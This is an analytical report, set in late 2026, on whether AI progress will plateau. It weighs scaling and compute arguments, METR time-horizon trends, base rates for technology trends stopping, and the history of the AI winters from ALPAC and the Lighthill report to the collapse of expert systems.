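Evidence about other kinds of work is more anecdotal. In November 2026, the newsletter *AI #196* called AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. It also reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next issue, *AI #197*, judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. These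 are one writer's opinions, but they fit the expectation that progress would be uneven.

Patel and colleagues' lesson, that developers will stack new sources of improvement, has so far been the better guide to capability. It is less useful for forecasting because it leaves open what the next source will be and how long it will last.

### The current case for a slowdown

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that a model's size has become a poor guide to its performance. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) points out that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* reports that she found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.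 She credits techniques that need little extra training compute, such as distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers.

Because these examples compare newer small models with older large ones, they show that training methods have improved but not that extra scale has stopped helping. The Llama 3 models are a better test of scale, because Meta trained them all at about the same time. Parameter count is also not the same as training compute. Developers often train a small model on much more text than its size would normally call for, because a small model is cheaper to run.

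Hooker's stronger argument is that scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's size, data and training compute to its performance, reliably predict only how well the model predicts text. Many practical abilities improve irregularly. According to *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretrained models have improved at predicting text. If Hooker is right, we can't infer from those figures how much better the models have become at useful tasks. The same uncertainty applies to forecasts of a stall. Hooker expects further progress from inference scaling, synthetic data and better ways for people to work with AI.

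Hennessy, a computer architect and former president of Stanford, applies the processor comparison to AI hardware. In a January 2026 slide headed "Deja Vu", he warns that specialised chips, which took over when the performance of general-purpose processors plateaued, are near the end of their first decade, with the "easy gains largely harvested". By his figures, the demand for training compute grows fourfold a year, about twice as fast as graphics processors improve. Developers have to make up the difference with more chips and longer training runs, which cost more and use more power.

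This is a closer comparison than the one between clock speed and pretraining, because AI chips face many of the same physical limits as earlier processors. It supports a forecast that the cost of computation will fall more slowly, but not, by itself, a forecast that AI capability will stop rising. Hennessy proposes responding to the slowdown by improving algorithms, models and chips together. Bogaart and colleagues also note that chips can improve much more at running models than their raw arithmetic speed suggests.

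In January, Hennessy gave the best AI system an F because it scored below 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions that he used as one measure of how far AI still had to go. In November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic reported that its own model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% with tools. The use of tools may make the two scores hard to compare.

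Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes and responds to an argument by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, that reinforcement learning takes far more computation to achieve the same gain as inference scaling, which means using more computation to answer questions. Ord started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation for inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since 100 is two tenfold increases, inference scaling gained 30 points per tenfold increase and reinforcement learning about 16. Ord treated the second rate as half the first, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much computation.

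He also argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to benefit from longer reasoning, which makes each use more expensive.

Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain, but gives two replies. The first is that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, there were few data points, and better training algorithms can change the slope. In one experiment, at a much smaller scale than o1, an improved algorithm gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computation.

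The other reply is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by less than the token count did, but it still fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs overall fall by a factor of five to ten each year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a later finding that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

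Last year's AI abilities get cheaper as prices fall, but a stall would appear first in the newest and most expensive abilities. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether the costs of those abilities are rising as AI agents take on longer tasks. Redwood Research replies that the cost of AI relative to a person doing the same work has not increased across successive leading models. If that is right, AI is completing longer tasks at about the same relative cost.

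Part of Ord's concern is hard to dispute, because developers could scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training computation only while it was a small share of that total. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase the computation used for reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and each further tenfold increase would raise total training computation more than fivefold. Epoch AI thought such growth could not last much more than a year. That year has passed and the capabilities index has kept rising, but the index alone cannot show whether the gains came from better reinforcement learning, larger pretraining or more computation when the models are used.

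### Electricity for data centres

People also use "power wall" to mean a shortage of electricity for AI data centres, which is a different problem from the heat that stopped clock speeds from rising. A larger electricity supply would not have cooled the processors of 2004. A data centre can keep every chip within its heat limit and still need more electricity than the local grid can deliver. New power stations and transmission lines would solve that problem, though they take time and money to build.

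Patel and colleagues mention Meta's plan for a two-gigawatt data centre in Louisiana. Two gigawatts would power 20 million processors drawing 100 watts each. By January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put AI's worldwide power capacity at about the peak power use of New York State.

The two problems are connected because efficiency has improved more slowly since Dennard scaling ended, so growth in computation requires more electricity. If the computing capacity added each year grew by a factor of 2.5 and chips did 40% more work per watt each year, the power needed for each year's new capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5/1.4, or about 1.8.

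Developers can get around the limit at one site by spreading a training run across several sites. Amdahl's law then applies literally, because the sites have to exchange results, and adding chips does not shorten the wait for those results. Patel and colleagues say engineers have already proposed several solutions.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each of the main bottlenecks would allow. It found that training runs could keep growing until 2030 if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives reasons to doubt that they will. Larger projects take longer to build, and investors who are unsure of the returns will probably want to see how one project performs before they pay for the next. This would slow the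 growth of computation even if it reached no physical limit. This slowdown had not yet appeared in the figures for November 2026, when Bogaart and colleagues reported that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. But data centres take so long to build that those figures partly reflect investment decisions from a year or more earlier.

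## How often do technology trends stop, and can people tell when?

Technology trends stop fairly often. In one collection of eleven trends, progress halted about once every 26 years, and the average halt lasted two decades. Halts are hard to predict because a trend that is about to flatten can look almost identical to one that will keep rising for years.

### Eleven technologies and their plateaus

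The clock-speed plateau is a single case, so it can't provide a base rate. Forecasters who want one can start with *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It covers eleven data series, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the land speed record and the longest bridge span. AI Impacts looked for visible changes in the graphs and did no statistical analysis. It counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21.

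Progress often resumed. The record for the longest bridge span stopped growing in 1937 and started again 45 years later. The altitude record for crewed flight, however, stopped rising in 1970 and had not been broken when AI Impacts published its list.

These figures give a rough yearly rate. The periods of progress add up to 23 × 20 = 460 years, and 18 of them ended in a plateau:

18 / 460 ≈ 3.9% a year

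If the same rate applied to AI, the chance of a plateau starting within two years would be 1 − 0.961², or about 8%.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why technology trends stop. A technology may run into a physical limit, as processors did with heat. Engineers may also run out of ways to improve a basic design, and progress then resumes only when someone introduces a new one. Other causes have little to do with what is technically possible. Cheap fuel reduces the incentive to build efficient tractors, regulation can hold a technology back, and the Second World War moved researchers to other work.

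The collection has serious flaws as a reference class. AI Impacts took its series from a 1981 book of case studies by Devendra Sahal and from its own earlier study of sudden jumps in technology. Neither source is a random sample. A technology that advances in jumps is likely to have flat stretches between them, so the rate is probably too high.

The count of 18 also includes two periods in which the energy of particle accelerators kept rising, but more slowly. Without them, the rate is about 3.5% a year. Eight of the 18 plateaus began between 1933 and 1943, so the Depression and the war may explain several of them at once, which would leave fewer independent cases than the count suggests.

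The shortest plateau on the list lasted five years, so a two-year pause in AI progress might not count as one, even though it would matter a great deal to investors.

Most of these technologies also improved far more slowly than AI. The closest match in speed is the intensity of artificial light. Lasers raised it by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, doubling it about every six months. It then did not rise for 19 years. This is only one case, but it shows very fast progress can stop abruptly.

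### Lindy's law

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, responds to people who dismiss graphs of AI progress on the grounds that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then flattens. Alexander agrees that nothing can grow forever, but he argues that we can't infer from this when growth will end.

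Alexander gives examples of forecasters who expected a trend to flatten too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, but in many countries they kept falling. The International Energy Agency, in its annual World Energy Outlook, repeatedly predicted that growth in new solar installations would stop, but it continued. (Alexander mistakenly attributes these forecasts to a "World Energy Organization".) He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

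Alexander thinks the best way to forecast when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. An epidemiologist can predict when an epidemic will slow from how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

He illustrates the idea with geysers. If a visitor reads on a sign that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at almost the end of a very long wait. If the last eruption was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

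The same reasoning gives a number for AI. Alexander dates the current era of progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. Suppose that 2026 is a random moment in the trend's life, so that the share of its life already over is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The trend will end within two years only if its whole life is shorter than nine years, which requires more than 7/9 of it to be over. The chance of that is:

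1 − 7/9 ≈ 22%

Alexander gets this figure by assuming a Pareto distribution, in which a few cases last far longer than the rest. He admits he does not know what that assumption means for AI.

### Why the two estimates differ

Lindy's law implies a higher chance that a trend will end early than AI Impacts' data do, even though Alexander was arguing against people who expect AI progress to flatten.

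| Chance that the trend ends within | Constant 3.9% a year | Lindy's law, trend aged 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8% | 22% |
| 5 years | 18% | 42% |
| 10 years | 33% | 59% |
| 20 years | 55% | 74% |

Under the constant rate, a trend's yearly risk of stopping is the same however old the trend is. Under Lindy's law, the yearly risk is one divided by the trend's age, so it falls from about 14% at seven years to 3.9% at about 26 years.

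The calculations also define the end of a trend differently. AI Impacts looked for plateaus lasting years, while Alexander applies Lindy's law to any change in a trend's shape, which could include a mild slowdown or even an acceleration. Alexander's broader definition explains part of the gap between 8% and 22%.

AI Impacts' rate is useful only if AI is similar enough to tractors and bridges. Lindy's law avoids that assumption, but its estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander says AI has improved dramatically since at least GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. If the trend started then, it is nine years old, and the risk of it stopping within two years falls to 18%.

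One could also argue that the trend started much later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. If that was the last change in the trend's shape, the trend dates from September 2024 and was about 1.7 years old when Alexander wrote. Lindy's law then gives a 1 − 1.7/3.7, or 54%, chance of another change within two years, but it doesn't specify which start date to use.

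### METR's time horizons

Much of the argument about whether AI progress is flattening concerns the time horizons that METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published since March 2025. METR (2026) estimates the chance that a model succeeds at a task with this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

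Suppose β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, so that the odds of success are h/t. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 95% of the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes. This is why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to alarm over the 50% figures. Many jobs need much greater reliability than 50%, and METR's 80% horizons are far shorter, though they follow a similar curve.

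Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate 50% horizons:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if its tests include many tasks too hard for the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the tests. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

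METR (2026) had tried to fix this problem in January by enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The new tasks also shortened the measured doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

By May, METR had again reached the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR says on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Such a limit can make progress appear to stop while models are still improving.

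METR (2026) also warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its series covers software tasks that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the series can't show how soon AI could replace human workers, because the tasks are too artificial and METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do any 16-hour job, but weaker reasons to doubt that newer models are better than older ones at the same tasks.

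On 20 November 2026, METR released a longer and more varied set of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

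### Fitting an S-curve

The best-known claim that METR's trend is flattening appeared in February 2026, in Ge, Bastani and Bastani's *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons and found that its inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to level off, had already passed.

A simple sigmoid has the formula:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

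K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, t is the date and m is the date of the inflection point. At the inflection point, h is half of K. After it, h is more than half of K, so it can no longer double.

The early part of a sigmoid contains almost no information about its ceiling. Suppose an exponential trend would put METR's time horizon at 10 hours today. A sigmoid that began on the same path would be at 9.9 hours if its ceiling were 1,000 hours, and at 9.99 if its ceiling were 10,000. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so nobody could tell these curves apart. The sigmoid with the lower ceiling would fall below the exponential by a factor of two only when the exponential reached 1,000 hours, and by then the sigmoid would be at its inflection point.

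Ge and colleagues found an earlier inflection partly because of how they measured errors. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. In their fit, a one-hour error on a recent model counts 3,600 times as much as a one-minute error on an old one, so the longest horizons, which METR measures least precisely, have the most influence on the curve.

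Later models have not followed this sigmoid. The leading model before Claude Opus 4.6 was GPT-5.2, with a horizon of about six hours by Lee's account. If the fitted curve was near that level, its ceiling was below 12 hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, although the interval extended down to five. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 16 hours or more is stronger evidence against such a low ceiling. Alexander lists this paper first among premature forecasts of flattening.

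The paper also contains a more careful model that is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of base and reasoning abilities, each of which follows its own sigmoid. Its projections were nearly the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off only later, so the spring results don't distinguish between the two. METR's November update counts against the sigmoid model, at least for tasks that a computer can check. The model also includes only two sources of improvement, though the paper acknowledges that there are others. If developers add another source, the predicted plateau moves.

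Ge and colleagues presented their work as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a definite forecast. They conceded that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their models had more adjustable numbers than METR's. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they still claim that the inflection has passed, and they call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

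Epoch AI's April 2026 study is one attempt at a fairer test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available at successive dates and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Across the three measures that had accelerated, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. For METR's series, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. None of the eight curves was a sigmoid, although two allowed the slope to fall. The study is therefore better evidence that progress had sped up by April than that it would not slow later.

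Extrapolating past growth can also be too pessimistic. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that models' no-CoT time horizon, the length of task they can do without writing out their reasoning, would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, their paper *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that this model's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

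### The scale changes the shape

Whether a curve has an inflection point depends on the units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, compares METR's time horizons, which rise exponentially, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises in nearly a straight line. Lewis argues that both show essentially the same picture, and that we have no theory of intelligence for deciding which scale is right.

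The logarithm of a simple sigmoid has no inflection point because it bends downwards from the start, which is a problem for Ge and colleagues' claim. But a quantity that has stopped rising is flat on every scale, so looking for complete halts, as AI Impacts did, is a more robust way to compare technologies than looking for inflection points.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, and estimated how hard each task was for AI separately from how long it took people. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series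 that improved steadily would appear to speed up as its horizon rose from 2 to 30 minutes and slow down afterwards.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their own estimates of the models' abilities, rescaled to match, the result was almost identical to METR's graph.

### Forecasting a slowdown from its causes

A causal model predicts a slowdown from changes in whatever drives progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), that driver is compute. The paper assumes that an AI model's time horizon depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time.

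Horizons and computation both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the paper's assumptions, this means that one growth rate is proportional to the other:

growth in horizon = c × growth in research compute

Research compute here includes both training and experiments. If its growth rate halves, the horizon's growth rate halves too, so a horizon that had doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

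The paper tested part of this using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. If the theory is right, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. One shared slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups of results, although the line levelled off somewhat at the top. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the paper does not treat the test as decisive.

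They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which computation grows more slowly from about 2028. In this scenario, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins. If extra computation also brings diminishing returns, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

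The weakest part of the model is its assumption that progress would have stayed steady if growth in computation had. The speed-up that came with reasoning models suggests that a new method can make progress faster without a matching increase in the growth of computation. The paper also assumes that a shortage of computation, not of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. That rules out AI systems speeding up AI research enough to replace additional computation. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, horizons could keep growing quickly even if growth in computation slowed.

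A post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts a slowdown for a different reason. It estimates that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. The forecast gives a cause and a date, so later results can test each.

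Growth in computation may slow as projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing stock adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model.

| Main task | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
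| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In 2025, OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and its stock of equipment was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects such a cluster around 2035.

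These delays are estimates, and some projects move much faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years. Epoch AI also expected that developers could keep increasing the compute for their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a larger share of their chips for training. Slower growth in the total stock of computing power might therefore take some time to affect new models.

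Even in the slower forecast, the stock grows by about 50% a year, from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years.

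## What caused the AI winters, and are the same causes present now?

Growth in computing on that scale depends on funders, and AI has lost them before. Ahead of each AI winter, a few backers paid for systems that impressed people in demonstrations, then withdrew when the systems proved too unreliable or expensive for ordinary use. Some of the same conditions exist in late 2026. AI developers again rely heavily on outside money, and two companies receive almost half of it. But OpenAI alone now earns tens of billions of dollars a year from customers, while the laboratories of the 1970s had almost nothing to sell.

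### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. For about a decade, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for research on it, mostly because they wanted to read Russian documents. Researchers hoped to produce useful English text without human editing. The goal had looked close in January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of chosen sentences.

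Ten years later the three agencies asked for an outside review, which the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) delivered in *Language and Machines* (1966). One of the systems it sampled translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and nobody was about to.

In a test on physics texts, people who read raw machine translations were 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After a translator had corrected the machine translations, readers were still 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower. Georgetown's corrected translations also took slightly longer to produce than ordinary human translations and cost more.

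ALPAC saw little need for machine translation. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator.

The ALPAC committee counted about $20 million in government spending on machine translation and related subjects over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks translation research in the United States received closer to $12–13 million, because the committee's total also covered conferences, work abroad and probably a good deal of computer equipment. He credits the committee's report with ending substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found that only a few US institutions still had machine translation projects.

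The committee had wanted less money for translation but more for the study of language. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. That was more than the government had been spending a year on machine translation. Pierce made the recommendation because reviewers feared that the report, read alone, might end research in computational linguistics too.

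The report did not cause all of the decline. Hutchins notes that projects at Harvard and the universities of Michigan and Washington had ended by 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued into the 1970s. He also thinks the committee unfairly compared general systems, two of them still prototypes, with a 1954 program that handled only a few prepared sentences. But he agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify the money.

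### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the dispute centred on Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran the country's most important AI laboratory. Researchers there were pressing for an expensive American computer of the kind most US laboratories used. The Science Research Council, which funded the work, asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an independent opinion. The council published his survey and several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

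Lighthill approved of research on automation, such as machines that read printed text, and on computer models of the brain. He thought both had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He objected to the work between them, which he called building robots. This work covered vision, everyday language and common-sense problem solving, and its supporters said it would unite automation and brain research in a single science. He found its results discouraging and the reasons for funding it weak.

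He blamed much of the disappointment on the "combinatorial explosion". Suppose that a program has to choose among ten options at each step. Ten steps give 10¹⁰, or ten billion, possible sequences. A computer ten times as fast can search only one step further in the same time. With b options at each step, a computer s times as fast gains:

extra steps = log s / log b

If a program has ten options at each step, a millionfold increase in speed lets it search only six steps further, so better hardware alone is not enough. Lighthill observed that programs succeeded only when they contained a lot of human knowledge about one particular problem, as the chemistry program DENDRAL did. This weakened the case for funding general methods.

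In 1972, some respected scientists were still making large promises. They wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took these letters as a reason to check how earlier predictions had turned out.

An overview that accompanies the report online describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade, but gives no figure for the money lost. The next attempt at a major British programme followed a review meeting in September 1982.

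AI researchers questioned whether Lighthill was qualified to judge their field. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* pointed out that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with it and cited no specific papers. Lighthill's independence is also doubtful. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council gave him a "preliminary steer", and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it quite a strong one. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

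In 1982, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because it allowed the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. If he was right, the most famous funding cut of the first AI winter was partly a decision about how to run one laboratory.

### The American defence cuts

Most US funding for AI came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in the early 1970s. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), ARPA supported fundamental research from 1962 at a few centres, chiefly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. MIT's Project MAC, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA awarded this money without formal competition and did not require particular results.

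Congress restricted this arrangement during the Vietnam War by limiting defence funding to research with a military purpose. It worried that the military was gaining too much power over university research, a concern that had little to do with whether AI was succeeding. Haigh dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973, while KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* points to a broader law, the Mansfield Amendment of November 1969.

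George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the mid-1970s, also applied the rule strictly. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes his tenure as the first prominent period when the agency took a narrow view of what was useful to the armed services. Skinner's *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (2012) is more favorable and credits him with mediating between the Pentagon and AI's leaders.

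The best-known cut was to speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon. By the usual account, DARPA had hoped for a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot, and was disappointed by one that understood only sentences with a restricted word order. According to Holloway's *The First AI Winter (1974–1980)*, DARPA cancelled grants worth $3 million a year, though this is a popular history and the exact sum may be inaccurate. Holloway presents the cut as following the Lighthill report, but Haigh finds it unclear whether an attack on one British laboratory much influenced American funders, who had their own reasons.

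### Was there a first winter?

Haigh argues that the first winter never happened, at least to AI as a whole, and that online summaries have done more than scholarly histories to spread the story. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership therefore grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% over the same nine years.

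The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books during the 1970s. Its use had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually describe as a golden age for AI.

This evidence shows that interest in AI kept growing, but we can infer little about funding from it, because joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh calls his count a first step and accepts that any DARPA cuts hurt the elite laboratories most. Members of those laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, which may be why people came to see their experience as typical of the whole field. Both accounts can be true if funding fell at a few famous places while AI spread to many others. Machine translation in the United States and AI in Britain did go through winters, but the evidence for a general collapse in the 1970s is weak.

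### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Haigh does accept the second winter, which he describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM). It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying a large set of rules. Their developers followed the lesson that Lighthill had drawn from DENDRAL, that a program needs detailed knowledge of its subject. Engineers interviewed a specialist, wrote down rules, and ran the program on test cases. When it made a mistake, they traced the rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of the idea, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a high-functioning professional.

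XCON was the standard example of success. It turned customers' orders for VAX computers into detailed plans for assembling them, and its first version had 480 rules. DEC, the manufacturer, said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. One founder remembered about one new company appearing each week.

The rules needed constant upkeep, however. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If we assume each cost the company $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million, so the systems could still have paid for themselves many times over. Most other companies had less valuable problems to solve. They had bought software to save on experts, but then had to hire AI specialists to maintain it, when a shortage of these specialists had already driven up wages.

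Many developers of expert systems used Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the most popular programming language in AI. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold them. The market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run Lisp well enough for much less money. Dennard scaling was making each new generation of general-purpose processors faster, and small companies making specialised chips could not keep up.

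### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments had added to the boom. One aim of Japan's Fifth Generation project was to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as an economic threat to the United States and called for a national programme comparable to the space shuttle. Britain and Europe launched their own programmes.

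DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress direct military applications, including self-driving vehicles. The plan assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Work on speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed, and federal budget cuts reduced the programme further. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and shifted to high-performance numerical computing. Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992 without the commercial success that its rivals had feared.

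The slump was deep and long. By 2010, English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the 1980s peak. Between 1995 and 2010, no one received the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work in AI. Other countries may have fared differently. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### The warning of 1984

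According to popular accounts, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned in 1984, while the boom was still growing, that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped.

Drew McDermott of Yale gave the most specific version when he introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" at that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He asked the audience to imagine the worst that could happen within five years.

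| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing fails because its vehicles do not work | DARPA abandoned the vehicle project in 1987 |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government gives up at once | The project disappointed, but Japan funded it until 1992 |
| Every start-up fails | The expert-system industry collapsed, though a few companies survived |
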